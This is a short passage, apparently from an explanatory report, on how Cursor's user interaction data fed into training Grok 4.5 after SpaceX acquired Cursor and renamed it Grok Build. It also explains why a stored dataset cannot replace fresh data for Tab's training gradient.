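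By late 2026, Cursor's user data were also going into much larger models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and in November *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product was now called Grok Build. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering users' interactions with code and software tools. Engineers can shuffle and filter a stored collection like this before training, which they can't do with a live stream. But the collection records how users reacted to earlier models, so it can't replace fresh data for the kind of gradient that Tab uses.
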